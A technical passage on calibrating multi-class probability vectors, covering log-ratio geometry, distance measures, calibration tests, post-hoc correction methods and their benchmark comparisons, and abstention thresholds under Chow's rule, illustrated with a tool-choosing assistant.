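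A single temperature changes the length of a model's log-ratio vectors but not their direction. It can therefore correct a model that exaggerates every log-ratio by the same factor, but not one that confuses refunds with complaints, because that model's vectors point in the wrong direction.

### Calibrated evidence for several hypotheses

A probability vector combines how common each option is with what the message shows. Log-ratio coordinates make this combination a sum:

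coordinates of the posterior = coordinates of the likelihoods + coordinates of the prior

Noé, Nautsch and colleagues (2025), in *The distribution of calibrated likelihood functions on the probability-likelihood Aitchison simplex*, use this to define calibration for the evidence alone. With two hypotheses, the evidence is a single number, the log-likelihood ratio, which forensic scientists and designers of speaker-recognition systems have long used. Let f₁ and f₂ be the densities of the reported number l among cases where hypothesis 1 or hypothesis 2 is true. The reports are calibrated if, for every l,

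ln( f₁(l) / f₂(l) ) = l

For example, if a calibrated system reports a log-likelihood ratio of ln 4 (about 1.39) in favour of a refund over a lookup, it must report that value four times as often among refund requests as among lookup requests. Researchers call this property idempotence because computing the log-likelihood ratio of the reported ratio returns the same number.

Noé and colleagues extend the definition to any number of hypotheses by replacing l with the isometric coordinates of the list of likelihoods. The definition then requires that the reported vector's densities under the K hypotheses, taken as a list of likelihoods, have that same vector as their coordinates. Combining calibrated evidence with the true prior gives canonically calibrated probabilities.

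Separating the two is useful when the mix of cases changes. Suppose refund requests become three times as common relative to the other two types. An assistant that would have given (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) should now give (0.50, 0.43, 0.07). Changing the prior makes this adjustment without retraining, but only if refund requests still look as they did before.

Idempotence also restricts the distribution of the evidence. Rearranging the definition gives f₂(l) = e^(−l) f₁(l). If f₁ is a normal density with mean μ and variance σ², multiplying it by e^(−l) gives a normal density with mean μ − σ² and the same variance, times the constant exp(σ²/2 − μ). Since f₂ must integrate to one, that constant is 1, so σ² = 2μ and the mean under hypothesis 2 is −μ.

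So if calibrated log-likelihood ratios for lookup against refund are normally distributed and average 2 on lookup requests, their standard deviation must also be 2. If a model doubled all of these ratios, their mean would be 4 and their variance 16, but calibrated ratios with a mean of 4 would have a variance of 8. As long as the distributions are normal, the variance divided by twice the mean gives the factor by which the model inflates the log-likelihood ratios.

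With more than two options, if the coordinates are normally distributed when one option is right, they are normally distributed with the same covariance matrix whichever option is right. That matrix also determines all the means, because for any pair of options, the average log-likelihood ratio of the first to the second is half its variance when the first is right. The matrix has one free number for each pair of options, so three for three options and 45 for ten.

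Noé and colleagues built a classifier that learns to map its inputs to these distributions, and compared it with two standard methods on handwritten digits.

| Method | Accuracy | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Linear discriminant analysis | 87.7% | 0.54 |
| Quadratic discriminant analysis | 96.2% | 0.86 |
| Classifier with constrained distributions | 94.4% | 0.22 |

The most accurate method had the worst log loss. It separated the digits well but assumed a distribution that didn't fit the data, so its probabilities were poor. The new classifier also makes strong assumptions. Its fitted distributions imply that an image of a 4 gives average log evidence of 5.1 for 4 over 9, or odds of about 160 to 1, which seems plausible. For an image of a 0, the average log evidence for 0 over 1 is 38.3, or odds of about 4 × 10¹⁶ to 1. A test set of 10,000 images is far too small to check such odds, so they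 depend on the normal curve being accurate far out in its tails.

### Three distances compared

The Fisher–Rao distance is another way to compare probability vectors, and it lies between ordinary differences and log-ratios. It starts from the square roots of the probabilities, which place every vector on a sphere, and measures the distance along the surface:

d(p, q) = 2 arccos( Σₖ √(pₖqₖ) )

Das, Dasgupta and Dutta (2025), in *Geometric Calibration and Neutral Zones for Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Class Classification*, use the Fisher–Rao distance to decide which cases to send to a person. This distance never exceeds π, even at the corners of the simplex. The distance from a vector to the corner for its top option is 2 arccos √(top probability), so it does not depend on how the rest of the probability is divided.

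The table shows two changes to the vector (0.90, 0.09, 0.01). The first makes the third option a hundred times less probable, and the second turns a clear favourite into a near tie.

| New vector | Euclidean | Fisher–Rao | Aitchison |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.90, 0.0999, 0.0001) | 0.014 | 0.18 | 3.80 |
| (0.50, 0.49, 0.01) | 0.57 | 0.94 | 1.68 |

Euclidean and Fisher–Rao distance both treat the second change as much larger, while Aitchison distance treats the first as more than twice as large.

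Whether that ranking is sensible depends on the loss from missing the third option. In the earlier three-tool example, let c be the loss from running tool 1 when tool 3 was right. The assistant should run tool 1 if c is below 191 under the original vector, or below about 19,000 under (0.90, 0.0999, 0.0001). If tool 3 prevents an irreversible mistake, so that c is 1,000, the two vectors lead to different actions and a distance of 0.014 badly understates the disagreement. If c is 1, the expected loss from running tool 1 is 0.1 under both vectors, and the difference between them doesn't matter.

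Small probabilities also matter when more evidence is coming. Suppose the customer's next message is 100 times as probable if option 3 is right as it is if either of the others is. The original vector becomes (0.45, 0.05, 0.50), and the altered one becomes (0.89, 0.10, 0.01). The Euclidean distance between them rises from 0.014 to 0.66, and the Fisher–Rao distance from 0.18 to 1.38. The Aitchison distance is still 3.80, because the update adds the same vector to both points in log-ratio coordinates, which doesn't change the distance between them. This is a good reason to consider ratios from the start when an agent will update its beliefs over many steps.

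A small Aitchison distance also guarantees a small relative error, which no Euclidean distance above zero can do. If the stated vector is within d of the true proportions, the ratio between any two options is wrong by at most a factor of e^(√2 d). Because both vectors sum to one, the same bound applies to each probability, and to every expected cost if no cost is negative. At d = 0.1 the factor is 1.15, so every expected cost is within about 15% of its true value, whatever the cost matrix.

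In practice, probabilities are rarely accurate enough for a measure this sensitive to small values. The vectors (0.90, 0.094, 0.006) and (0.90, 0.086, 0.014) are the same when rounded to two decimals, but their Aitchison distance is 0.73, about half the distance from (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to the uniform vector. Rounding 0.0001 to two decimals gives 0.00, which makes the distance infinite. The data needed to check tiny probabilities are also scarce. To show with 95% confidence that an option is right less than 0.02% of the time, an operator would need about 15,000 comparable cases in which that option was never right.

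Long lists of options make this worse, because every option counts equally. Suppose an agent has 150 tools, and the log-probabilities of the 149 unlikely ones contain random errors with a standard deviation of 1. Those errors alone produce an Aitchison distance of about 12. Lowering the top probability from 0.9 to 0.6 and raising the others in proportion produces a distance of only 1.8. The distance would therefore mostly reflect noise in the probabilities of the unlikely tools.

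Log-ratio coordinates are also awkward for groups of options. The vectors (0.70, 0.15, 0.15) and (0.70, 0.29, 0.01) both give the first option odds of 7 to 3 against the rest. But the first option's centred log-ratio is 1.03 in the first vector and 1.71 in the second, because it is measured against the geometric mean of all the entries, which one tiny entry can pull down. Aitchison recognised the problem in a medical example, in which doctors first divided the probability between a malignant tumour and two benign conditions, then divided the benign part between those two. He recommended adding the benign probabilities and using the plain odds of malignant against benign, and warned against letting elegant mathematics complicate a simple question.

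### Why there is no simple log-ratio calibration error

Every stated vector without zeros is infinitely far from every observed label in Aitchison distance, because a label is a corner of the simplex, such as (1, 0, 0), and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. This is the first obstacle to defining calibration error as the average Aitchison distance between the stated vectors and the truth.

Replacing the zeros with a small number ε doesn't solve the problem, because the result depends on ε. The Aitchison distance from (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) is 2.5 to the label (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) and 6.2 to the label (0.9998, 0.0001, 0.0001). Squared Aitchison distance to such a label is also not a proper score. The report that minimizes its expected value is the vector whose log-ratio coordinates equal the average coordinates of the labels. If the three options are right 70%, 20% and 10% of the time, the best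 report is (0.86, 0.09, 0.05) when ε is 0.01, and (0.99, 0.01, 0.004) when ε is 0.0001. The measure would therefore reward overconfidence, and more so for smaller ε.

Comparing stated vectors with the observed frequencies in a bin is little better. If an option is right 1% of the time, a bin of 50 cases has a 61% chance of containing none where it is right. Its observed frequency is then zero, and the distance is infinite again.

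Compositional statisticians have struggled with zeros for decades. Aitchison considers replacing them reasonable when an instrument has missed a trace of something, but says that replacement almost always fails when a part is truly absent. Noé and colleagues argue that a forecaster should remove logically impossible options from the list and never give zero probability to any that remain. This rule is sensible for forecasts but doesn't help with labels. One can also replace the logarithm with a small power of each proportion, which is defined at zero. *Aitchison’s Compositional Data Analysis 40 Years On* reports that such transforms work well on data from geochemistry and genomics. However, the choice of power affects the answer, much as the choice of ε did.

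The other obstacle, which would remain even without zeros, is that calibration concerns arithmetic averages, while the centre of a set of vectors in this geometry is a geometric mean. Suppose a calibrated forecaster gives an event a probability of 0.9 on half of all days and 0.5 on the rest. The event happens on 70% of days, which matches the arithmetic average of the forecasts. But the odds are 9 to 1 and 1 to 1, and their geometric mean is 3 to 1, so the log-ratio centre is 0.75. Comparing this centre with the observed frequency would make a perfectly calibrated forecaster look overconfident.

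Narrow bins don't remove the discrepancy near the edges, where confident models put most of their predictions. A calibrated forecaster who states 0.90 and 0.999 equally often is right 95% of the time, but the log-ratio centre of those forecasts is 0.99. Aitchison notes that arithmetic averaging of compositions lacks the convenient properties of perturbation and powering. In *Explaining a probabilistic prediction on the simplex with Shapley compositions*, Noé, Perelló-Nieto and colleagues (2024) start from the log-ratio centre of a model's predictions and show how each feature of an input moves the prediction away from it. That centre is a reasonable reference point for an explanation, but it needn't match how often each option is right.

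### Log loss in terms of ratios

Log loss avoids both obstacles. It depends only on the ratios between the stated probabilities, since

−ln p_y = ln Σⱼ (pⱼ / p_y)

where y is the right option. But it never takes the logarithm of a label, and as a proper score it doesn't reward overconfidence.

Log loss also weights the log-ratio of true to stated probability for each option by how often that option occurs. Suppose the true proportions are (0.90, 0.09, 0.01). Stating (0.90, 0.0999, 0.0001) raises the expected log loss by 0.037, while stating (0.50, 0.49, 0.01) raises it by 0.38. The false near tie is therefore ten times as bad as the understated rare option, which reverses their ranking by Aitchison distance. Swapping the true and stated values in the first example would give an increase of only 0.010, so log loss penalises understating a rare option more than overstating it by the same factor.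 It does not account for how harmful each mistake is, so an operator who fears one rare mistake has to check that option's probabilities separately.

### Slopes and intercepts

A regression in log-ratio coordinates shows whether a model's probabilities are too extreme or not extreme enough, which a total log loss doesn't show. Mattei and Loureiro trace the idea to the statistician David Cox, who in 1958 tested yes/no forecasts by fitting a slope to their log-odds. Calibration requires a slope of 1. A slope below 1 means the forecasts vary too much, and a slope above 1 means they vary too little. Medical researchers still use versions of this test.

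Vennos, Xing and Franck (2026), in *Multiclass Calibration Assessment and Recalibration of Probability Predictions*, extend it to K options. They choose one option as a baseline, and for every other option k they fit an intercept aₖ and a slope bₖ:

ln(rₖ / r_K) = aₖ + bₖ ln(pₖ / p_K)

Here p is the stated vector, r is the corrected one, and class K is the baseline. The fit maximises the likelihood of the observed labels, which is the same as minimising log loss, so it doesn't require taking log-ratios of the labels. If the model is canonically calibrated, the fitted intercepts are all 0 and the fitted slopes are all 1, apart from noise. A likelihood-ratio test checks all 2(K − 1) intercepts and slopes together.

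Vennos and colleagues applied the test to an image classifier on CIFAR-10. The nine slopes, fitted on 8,000 images, were between 0.62 and 0.73, with standard errors of 0.04 or less, so the classifier was clearly overconfident for every option. At a slope of 0.7 and an intercept of zero, stated odds of 100 to 1 correspond to real odds of about 25 to 1. A random forest that sorted people into seven weight categories was underconfident, with slopes from 1.7 to 4.7. At a slope of 2, stated odds of 4 to 1 correspond to real odds of 16 to 1. The individual slopes for the random forest are rough, because they came from only 396 people and the largest has a standard error of almost 1.

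The likelihood-ratio test can also find errors that ECE misses. After temperature scaling, the image classifier's ECE on 2,000 other images fell from 0.035 to 0.020, about as low as any correction achieved. But the test still rejected calibration, with a p-value of 0.002, and the estimates suggested that the cat and dog classes were the cause. The single temperature had corrected the overall length of the vectors but not the errors specific to those two classes.

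Temperature scaling can be used on models without logits, because the identity from Mattei and Loureiro shows that it needs only the stated probabilities. Vennos and colleagues say it can't, and present their method as an alternative for such models. The main difficulty for both methods is probabilities of zero, because the user has to choose a replacement for them before taking logarithms. A random forest, for example, gives an option a probability of exactly zero when no tree votes for it.

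The choice of baseline also affects the model when options have different slopes, because the corrected ratio of two such options depends on the baseline's probability as well as on their own. Vennos and colleagues found that this effect was small in practice. If all the options share one slope and there are no intercepts, the choice of baseline has no effect, and the slope is 1/T, the reciprocal of the best-fitting temperature. This version is often the only practical one for long lists of options, since an agent with 150 tools would otherwise need 298 separate estimates.

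A slope of 1 is necessary for calibration but not sufficient. A model could exaggerate moderate log-ratios and understate extreme ones, yet the best straight line could still have a slope of 1. If software acts alone only when the top probability is above 0.95, the fitted slope may be determined mostly by cases outside that range.

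## Correcting a probability vector after training

A correction method is a function from the simplex to the simplex that takes a trained model's probability vector and returns a better one, without changing the model. An operator fits it on labelled cases held back from training, usually by minimising log loss. The ideal function would replace each vector with the proportion of cases in which each option is right when the model gives that vector. Nobody can estimate those proportions for every vector, so each method searches a limited family of functions. The family needs to be large enough to express the model's errors but small enough to avoid fitting the noise in a small sample.

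### Temperature, vector and matrix scaling

The main methods take the logarithm of each option's stated probability, zₖ = ln pₖ, compute a new score for each option from these logarithms, and apply softmax to the scores. In methods that need a baseline, option K is the baseline and its new score is 0.

| Method | New score for option k | Parameters | 4 options | 150 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
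| Temperature scaling | zₖ / T | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Linear log-odds | aₖ + bₖ(zₖ − z_K) | 2(K − 1) | 6 | 298 |
| Vector scaling | aₖ + bₖzₖ | 2K | 8 | 300 |
| Affine map of additive log-ratios | aₖ + Σⱼ Aₖⱼ(zⱼ − z_K) | K(K − 1) | 12 | 22,350 |
| Matrix scaling, Dirichlet calibration | aₖ + Σⱼ Wₖⱼzⱼ | K² + K | 20 | 22,650 |

Temperature scaling corrects a model that exaggerates, or understates, every log-ratio by the same factor. Mattei and Loureiro show that at the best temperature T, the average log loss on the calibration cases equals the average entropy of the scaled vectors, which is the log loss we would expect if those vectors were accurate. The two only have to match on average, so overconfidence about refunds can offset underconfidence about lookups. The fit also fails if the model got every calibration case right, because T then falls to zero and every top probability rises to 1. This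 can happen by luck in a small sample, and one remedy is to keep T at or above 1.

Kull and colleagues found that temperature scaling hardly helped LeNet-5, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-10. Temperature scaling lowered the classwise calibration error, summed over the ten classes, from 0.198 to 0.171, while Dirichlet calibration lowered it to 0.052.

Vector scaling gives each option its own slope and intercept, so it can correct a model that regularly gives one option too little. Suppose the four-tool assistant understates refunds, and the fit leaves every slope at 1 but gives refunds an intercept of ln 3. The vector (0.62, 0.25, 0.08, 0.05) becomes (0.41, 0.50, 0.05, 0.03), and the refund overtakes the lookup. Such changes can raise or lower accuracy. Every method in the table is linear in the log-probabilities, and Mattei and Loureiro prove that temperature scaling is the only linear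 method that never changes the top option. (It can still change which of two cases has the higher top probability, which matters for abstention.)

Vector scaling can't repair confusions between particular pairs of options, because the corrected ratio of two options depends only on the stated probabilities of those two. Suppose the assistant assigns 0.85 to a refund for one message and 0.85 to an address change for another, with 0.05 for each remaining tool. If many customers who seem to want a refund actually want to complain, complaints should be more probable than lookups for the first message but not for the second. Vector scaling gives the same ratio of complaints to lookups for both messages, whereas matrix scaling can give different ratios because the complaint's score may also depend on the refund's probability.

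### Dirichlet calibration and maps of log-ratios

Kull and colleagues reach the matrix formula from an assumption about the model's outputs. Suppose that among the cases where option j is right, the model's vectors follow a Dirichlet distribution, a standard family of distributions on the simplex. Its density is proportional to

p₁^(αⱼ₁ − 1) × … × p_K^(αⱼ_K − 1)

and the logarithm of this is a weighted sum of z₁ to z_K. Bayes' rule adds the logarithm of how common option j is, and softmax turns the totals into probabilities. The weights Wⱼₖ are therefore αⱼₖ − 1. The method can work even if the vectors don't follow Dirichlet distributions. K + 1 of its parameters are redundant, since adding the same amount to every option's score changes nothing.

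The fitted weights can show which options a model confuses. For a classifier of photographed digits, the largest off-diagonal weight raised the probability of a 2 whenever the model gave a high probability to an 8. After the correction, the classifier confused 2 with 8 in 26 fewer cases.

Das and colleagues apply a matrix and intercepts to additive log-ratios, which compare each option with the baseline. This can also repair confusions between pairs. With two options there is only one log-ratio, and the map becomes

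ln(r / (1 − r)) = a + b ln(p / (1 − p))

where p is the stated probability and r the corrected one. This is Platt scaling, a standard correction for yes/no forecasts. Das and colleagues also require the diagonal entries of the matrix to add up to K − 1. Taken literally, that would fix b at 1 for two options, which contradicts the reduction to Platt scaling. With more options it would fix the average slope at 1, so the map could not correct a model that exaggerates every log-ratio equally.

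The linear log-odds model of Vennos and colleagues, which the previous section used as a test, keeps only the diagonal of that matrix. Like vector scaling, it can correct a separate exaggeration or bias for each option, but it can't learn a separate correction for each pair of options. For one blurry photograph of a plane, it lowered the probability of "plane" from 0.94 to 0.80 and raised that of "cat" from 0.04 to 0.12.

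The test statistic is twice the amount by which the best correction of this form reduces total log loss. For a calibrated model and a large sample, it follows a chi-squared distribution with 2(K − 1) degrees of freedom, so its average is 18 with ten classes. On 2,000 held-out CIFAR-10 images, Vennos and colleagues measured 123 before correction and 25 after, the latter giving a p-value of 0.13. Vector scaling also passed, with a p-value of 0.14, but temperature scaling failed. A model that passes could still confuse particular pairs of options.

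### One option at a time

A simpler approach treats each option as a yes/no forecast. The operator fits K separate corrections, one per option, using any binary calibration method, such as histogram binning or isotonic regression. The corrected probabilities often do not sum to 1, so the operator divides each by their sum. Kull and colleagues note that the resulting vector may not be calibrated even if every separate correction was.

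Suppose an assistant with three tools receives two kinds of message equally often. The options are a lookup, a refund and a complaint.

| | First kind of message | Second kind of message |
|---|---|---|
| Stated probabilities | (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) | (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) |
| True frequencies | (0.6, 0.4, 0) | (0.7, 0, 0.3) |
| After separate corrections | (0.6, 0.2, 0) | (0.7, 0.2, 0.3) |
| After renormalising | (0.75, 0.25, 0) | (0.58, 0.17, 0.25) |

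Each separate correction is exact. When the model gives a refund a probability of 0.2, a refund is right 40% of the time on one kind of message and never on the other, so 0.2 is correct on average. But the corrected probabilities sum to 0.8 for the first kind and 1.2 for the second. Renormalising them changes the lookup's probabilities, which were accurate, from 0.6 to 0.75 for the first kind and from 0.7 to about 0.58 for the second. A system that acts at 0.7 or above would then run the lookup on messages where it is right 60% of the time, and send those where it is right 70% of the time to a person.

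### Structured matrix scaling

Even matrix scaling can be too simple. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration*, show this for logits that are normally distributed within each class. With two classes, the correct log-odds are then a quadratic function of the stated logit l:

A l² + B l + C, with A = 1/(2σ₀²) − 1/(2σ₁²)

where σ₁ and σ₀ are the standard deviations of the logit when the event does and does not happen. If they are equal, A is zero and Platt scaling is enough.

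Suppose half of all messages are refund requests. Their logits have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2, while the logits of the other messages have a mean of −2 and a standard deviation of 1.

| Stated logit | Stated probability of a refund request | True probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| −2 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| −4 | 0.018 | 0.039 |
| −6 | 0.0025 | 0.33 |

The stated probability is too low at 0.50, too high at 0.12 and too low again at 0.018, so no single slope and intercept can correct it. At a logit of −6, both groups are four standard deviations from their averages. The refund requests have twice the standard deviation, so their density there is half that of the other messages, which makes the true probability 1/3. Messages this extreme are very rare, but the errors at logits between 0 and −4 affect many messages.

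With K options, the quadratic map has K³ + K² + K parameters, or 1,110 for ten options and about 3.4 million for 150. Berta and colleagues fitted it only to yes/no tasks, where it did better on average than the straight line. For tasks with more options, they used matrix scaling and tried to stop it from overfitting.

Their method, structured matrix scaling, first applies temperature scaling and then computes the scores

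aₖ + (1 + vₖ)zₖ + Σ_{j≠k} Mₖⱼzⱼ

The fit adds to the log loss a penalty on each of three parameter groups: the intercepts a, the slope adjustments v and the cross-option weights M. If M is zero, the map is vector scaling, and if v and a are also zero, it is temperature scaling.

The penalties grow with the number of parameters in a group and shrink as calibration cases are added. In the simplest setting, with K options and n cases, they multiply the sums of squares of a and v by K/n each, and that of M by K(K − 1)/n. With four options and 1,000 cases, these factors are 0.004 and 0.012, so the data can easily outweigh the penalties. With 150 options and 1,000 cases, the factors are 0.15 and 22, which pushes M almost to zero.

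Berta and colleagues compared the methods on 1,365 combinations of model, tabular data set and test split. Matrix scaling without penalties raised the average log loss by 0.064. Temperature scaling lowered it by 0.015, and structured matrix scaling by 0.021.

The strength of the penalty can matter more than the formula. Two groups applied Dirichlet calibration to the same network on CIFAR-100, fitting 10,100 parameters to 5,000 calibration images. Kull and colleagues chose the penalties by cross-validation, and log loss fell from 2.02 to 1.06. Berta and colleagues used a fixed default penalty to save time, and log loss rose by 1.08. A flexible method used with its default settings therefore needs to be checked on fresh data.

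### What CalArena found

The same four researchers then ran a much larger comparison, *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026), on 1,791 pairs of a model and a data set, 632 of them with three or more classes. They scored each correction by how much it lowered the Brier score on test data. A correction can't reduce refinement loss, so any improvement must come from better calibration. If a correction blurs useful distinctions between cases, its score gets worse.

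The table shows the average reduction in Brier score, where a negative number means the correction made the score worse. The methods in the last three rows correct one option at a time and then renormalise.

| Correction | Older tabular models (520) | Newer tabular models (84) | Image models (20) | ImageNet, 1,000 classes (8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 0.0041 | −0.0002 | 0.041 | 0.0032 |
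| Vector scaling | 0.0050 | 0.0000 | 0.048 | 0.0000 |
| Matrix scaling | −0.0004 | −0.0006 | −0.101 | not run |
| Dirichlet calibration | 0.0036 | −0.0001 | 0.001 | not run |
| Structured matrix scaling | 0.0063 | 0.0002 | 0.052 | not run |
| Platt scaling | 0.0050 | 0.0000 | 0.045 | 0.0011 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.0045 | −0.0006 | 0.042 | −0.0146 |
| Equal-count histogram binning | −0.0439 | −0.0181 | −0.051 | −0.651 |

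Structured matrix scaling had the best overall record on the first three groups. On image models, it beat about 95% of the other methods on average. Its lead on the older tabular models is less independent evidence, because its inventors had tuned its default penalties on half of those data sets. On the newer tabular models, no correction lowered the Brier score by more than 0.0003 on average, and several raised it.

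How much a more flexible method helps also depends on which probabilities the software uses. On image models, temperature scaling lowered the ECE of the top probability by 0.086, and structured matrix scaling lowered it by 0.089. A system that only compares the top probability with a threshold would therefore gain little from the extra parameters. The Brier scores suggest that a system with a full cost matrix would gain more.

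With 1,000 classes, matrix methods need about a million parameters, and Berta and colleagues did not run them. The best method they ran at that size was ensemble temperature scaling, which averages the original vector, the temperature-scaled vector and the uniform vector, using fitted weights. It lowered the Brier score by 0.0042. A penalised version of vector scaling lowered it by 0.0033, about as much as temperature scaling did.

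Histogram binning lowered accuracy on ImageNet by 74 percentage points. The method sorts the calibration images by their probability for one class, divides them into ten equal groups, and replaces each probability with the share of its group that belongs to the class. Only about one image in 1,000 belongs to any given class, so even if all of those images land in the top group, they make up just 1% of it, and the corrected probability can hardly exceed 0.01. An average image is in the top group for 100 classes, which all end up with similar probabilities. Histogram binning still lowered ECE by 0.028, almost as much as temperature scaling did, because a model with low confidence and low accuracy can have a low ECE.

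All these corrections used probabilities rather than logits. Kull and colleagues found a small advantage for logits, usually below 1%. In CalArena's image experiments, logits gave no significant advantage, and vector scaling did much worse on raw ImageNet logits than on probabilities. These results are encouraging for anyone whose vendor returns only probabilities, but CalArena includes no language models, so its rankings may not apply to them.

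### One temperature for lists of different lengths

None of these experiments covers models that accept a new list of options with each call. Vector and matrix scaling attach parameters to particular options, so they have none for a tool that the caller has just added. Temperature scaling works with any list, but the same temperature has very different effects on short and long lists.

Suppose the top option's logit is 8 above those of its rivals, which are all equal. Dividing the logits by T gives a top probability of

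1 / (1 + (K − 1)e^(−8/T))

| Options | Top probability at T = 1 | Top probability at T = 2.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.9997 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 0.999 | 0.89 |
| 20 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| 50 | 0.98 | 0.40 |
| 150 | 0.95 | 0.18 |

When the top option's logit leads each of its K − 1 rivals by 8, its log-odds at temperature T are 8/T − ln(K − 1). Raising T shrinks the first term but doesn't change the second, which is 1.4 with 5 options and 5.0 with 150. Suppose a vendor fits T = 2.3 on lists of five because answers like this one are right 89% of the time there. If they are also right 89% of the time on lists of 150, the correct temperature for those lists is 1.13. At 2.3, the model would be so underconfident that a system with a threshold of 0.5 would send every such case to a person. Fitting on long lists and then using short ones would make the model overconfident, since T = 1.13 gives a top probability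 of 0.997 with five options.

Equal rivals are an extreme case. If four rivals are 8 below the top option and the other 145 are 16 below, the top probability at T = 2.3 is 0.79 instead of 0.18. Those 145 options would have almost no effect at T = 1, but the higher temperature gives them a combined probability of about 11%. The effect of a long list therefore depends on how far its unlikely options are below the top one, which varies by application. Measurements with 150 tools, covered below under tool selection, show that stored temperatures do fail in practice. An operator whose lists vary in length can fit a separate temperature for each range of lengths, but each temperature needs its own labelled cases.

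## Abstention: which score should stop the system

A system that can abstain needs a score to compare with a threshold, and most systems use the top probability. The argument for this choice is based on Chow's rule, which C. K. Chow set out in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970).

### Chow's rule

Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing, and abstaining costs c, which is between 0 and 1. Let qₖ be the chance that option k is right, given everything the system knows about the case. Answering with option k has an expected cost of 1 − qₖ, which is lowest for the most probable option. Abstaining is cheaper than that answer if c is less than 1 − max qₖ, so the system should

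abstain if max qₖ < 1 − c

If asking a customer to rephrase costs a fifth as much as a wrong answer (c = 0.2), the system should answer only when its chance of being right is at least 1 − c, or 0.8. The highest of K probabilities is at least 1/K, so a system should never abstain if c is above 1 − 1/K. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states the rule with a c that can differ from case to case, so an assistant could abstain less readily with a customer who has already answered two questions. If some errors cost more than others, abstaining becomes one more row in the cost matrix, like "do more tests" in a medical example from Ferrer.

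Calibration matters because nobody knows q, so the system uses the stated probabilities instead and abstains when the top one is below 1 − c. The stated probabilities don't have to be exact. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that with c = 0.2, it makes no difference whether the chance of being right is above 0.88 or above 0.96, because the system answers either way. Overconfidence leads to a wrong decision only when the stated probability is above the threshold and the true chance is below it.

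For a system that sees only the probability vector, the best possible score is the chance that the top option is right among all cases with that same vector:

r(v) = P(Y = C | p(X) = v)

Under canonical calibration, r(v), the probability that the top option is correct given the full vector v, equals the top probability. Confidence calibration only requires the two to agree on average across predictions with the same top probability. Suppose a model outputs (0.7, 0.3, 0) and (0.7, 0.15, 0.15) equally often, and its top option is correct 90% of the time for the first vector and 50% for the second. Its average accuracy is 70%, so it satisfies confidence calibration. If a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and abstaining has a loss of 0.4, a system that answers whenever the top probability exceeds 0.6 will answer every case, with an average loss of 0.3. A system that knew r(v) would answer only when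 the model outputs the first vector, reducing the average loss to 0.25.

*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule is not optimal when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. Separate thresholds would help with the earlier model, which gave 0.8 to its predictions of both A and B but was much less reliable when it predicted B. They wouldn't help here, because both vectors have the same top option.

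### Coverage, selective risk and ranking

Many operators can't quantify how bad an abstention is, but they can say what error rate they would accept or how many cases their staff can review. Coverage is the share of cases that the system answers itself. Selective risk is its average loss on those cases, which equals the error rate when all errors count equally.

Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, compare three versions of the problem, in which the operator fixes the penalty for abstaining, a maximum selective risk or a minimum coverage. They prove that the same kind of policy is optimal for all three. It ranks cases by the expected loss from answering and answers those below a cut-off. Ties at the cut-off may require a random draw. Suppose half of all cases have a 2% chance of error, the other half have a 10% chance, and the operator will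 accept a 5% error rate among answered cases. Answering only the lower-risk half gives an error rate of 2% with a coverage of 50%, and answering everything gives 6%. Answering the lower-risk half and a random 60% of the rest gives 5%, with a coverage of 80%.

A risk–coverage curve shows the selective risk at every coverage. To draw it, we sort the cases from highest score to lowest and compute the error rate among the first one, the first two, and so on. The area under the curve is the average of these error rates. If five sorted answers are right, right, wrong, right and wrong, the error rates are 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4 and 2/5, and the area is 0.20. A perfect score would put both errors last, for an area of 0.13. The area weights every coverage equally, but an operator uses only one. Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, note that when two models' curves cross,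 which model is better depends on the coverage.

The curve depends only on the order of the cases. If a vendor squared every top probability, this would ruin the calibration but leave the curve unchanged, and the operator would only need a new threshold. Calibration and the ability to rank errors are therefore separate properties. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, tested this with three networks on CIFAR-100. Temperature scaling lowered ECE for all three but left their curves about as far from the perfect one as before. Averaging the predictions of five separately trained networks brought the curves closest to it. They also cite experiments in which vector scaling and Dirichlet calibration made the ranking of errors worse, although vector scaling lowered the Brier score of CalArena's image models.

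To check whether a score misses something, an operator can train a second model to predict, from the input, whether the first model is right. Franc and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, fitting the second model with squared error recovers the correct ranking. If the second model finds errors better than the top probability does, the operator could use its predictions as the score.

### Seven scores on two vectors

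Researchers have proposed many alternatives to the top probability. The table compares seven scores on two vectors, a and b.

| Score | a = (0.50, 0.49, 0.01) | b = (0.48, 0.26, 0.26) | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 0.50 | 0.48 | a |
| Entropy (lower is more certain) | 0.74 | 1.05 | a |
| Sum of squared probabilities | 0.49 | 0.37 | a |
| Difference between the top two | 0.01 | 0.22 | b |
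| Log-ratio of the top two | 0.02 | 0.61 | b |
| Aitchison norm | 3.19 | 0.50 | a |
| Largest centred log-ratio, divided by the norm | 0.41 | 0.82 | b |

If the model is canonically calibrated, its answer is right 50% of the time for a and 48% for b, so the top probability ranks them correctly. Under Chow's rule, this small difference matters only if the penalty for abstaining is between 0.50 and 0.52.

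The log-ratio of the top two is higher for b because a's top two options are almost tied. This makes it a poor guide to whether an answer is right, but it can help show when a question would be useful. Suppose the system can ask the customer, "Is it the second option?" The reply would raise the chance of a right answer from 0.50 to 0.99 for a, but only from 0.48 to 0.74 for b. A log-ratio near zero is a good reason to ask about the top two options if the others are improbable.

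The Aitchison norm strongly favours a, but only because a nearly rules out the third option. Changing a to (0.50, 0.4999, 0.0001) would raise its norm from 3.19 to 6.95, although the first two options would be even closer to a tie. Entropy has a milder form of the same fault. It is lower for (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0, 0) than for (0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), which implies more certainty, even though an accurate model is right more often with the second vector.

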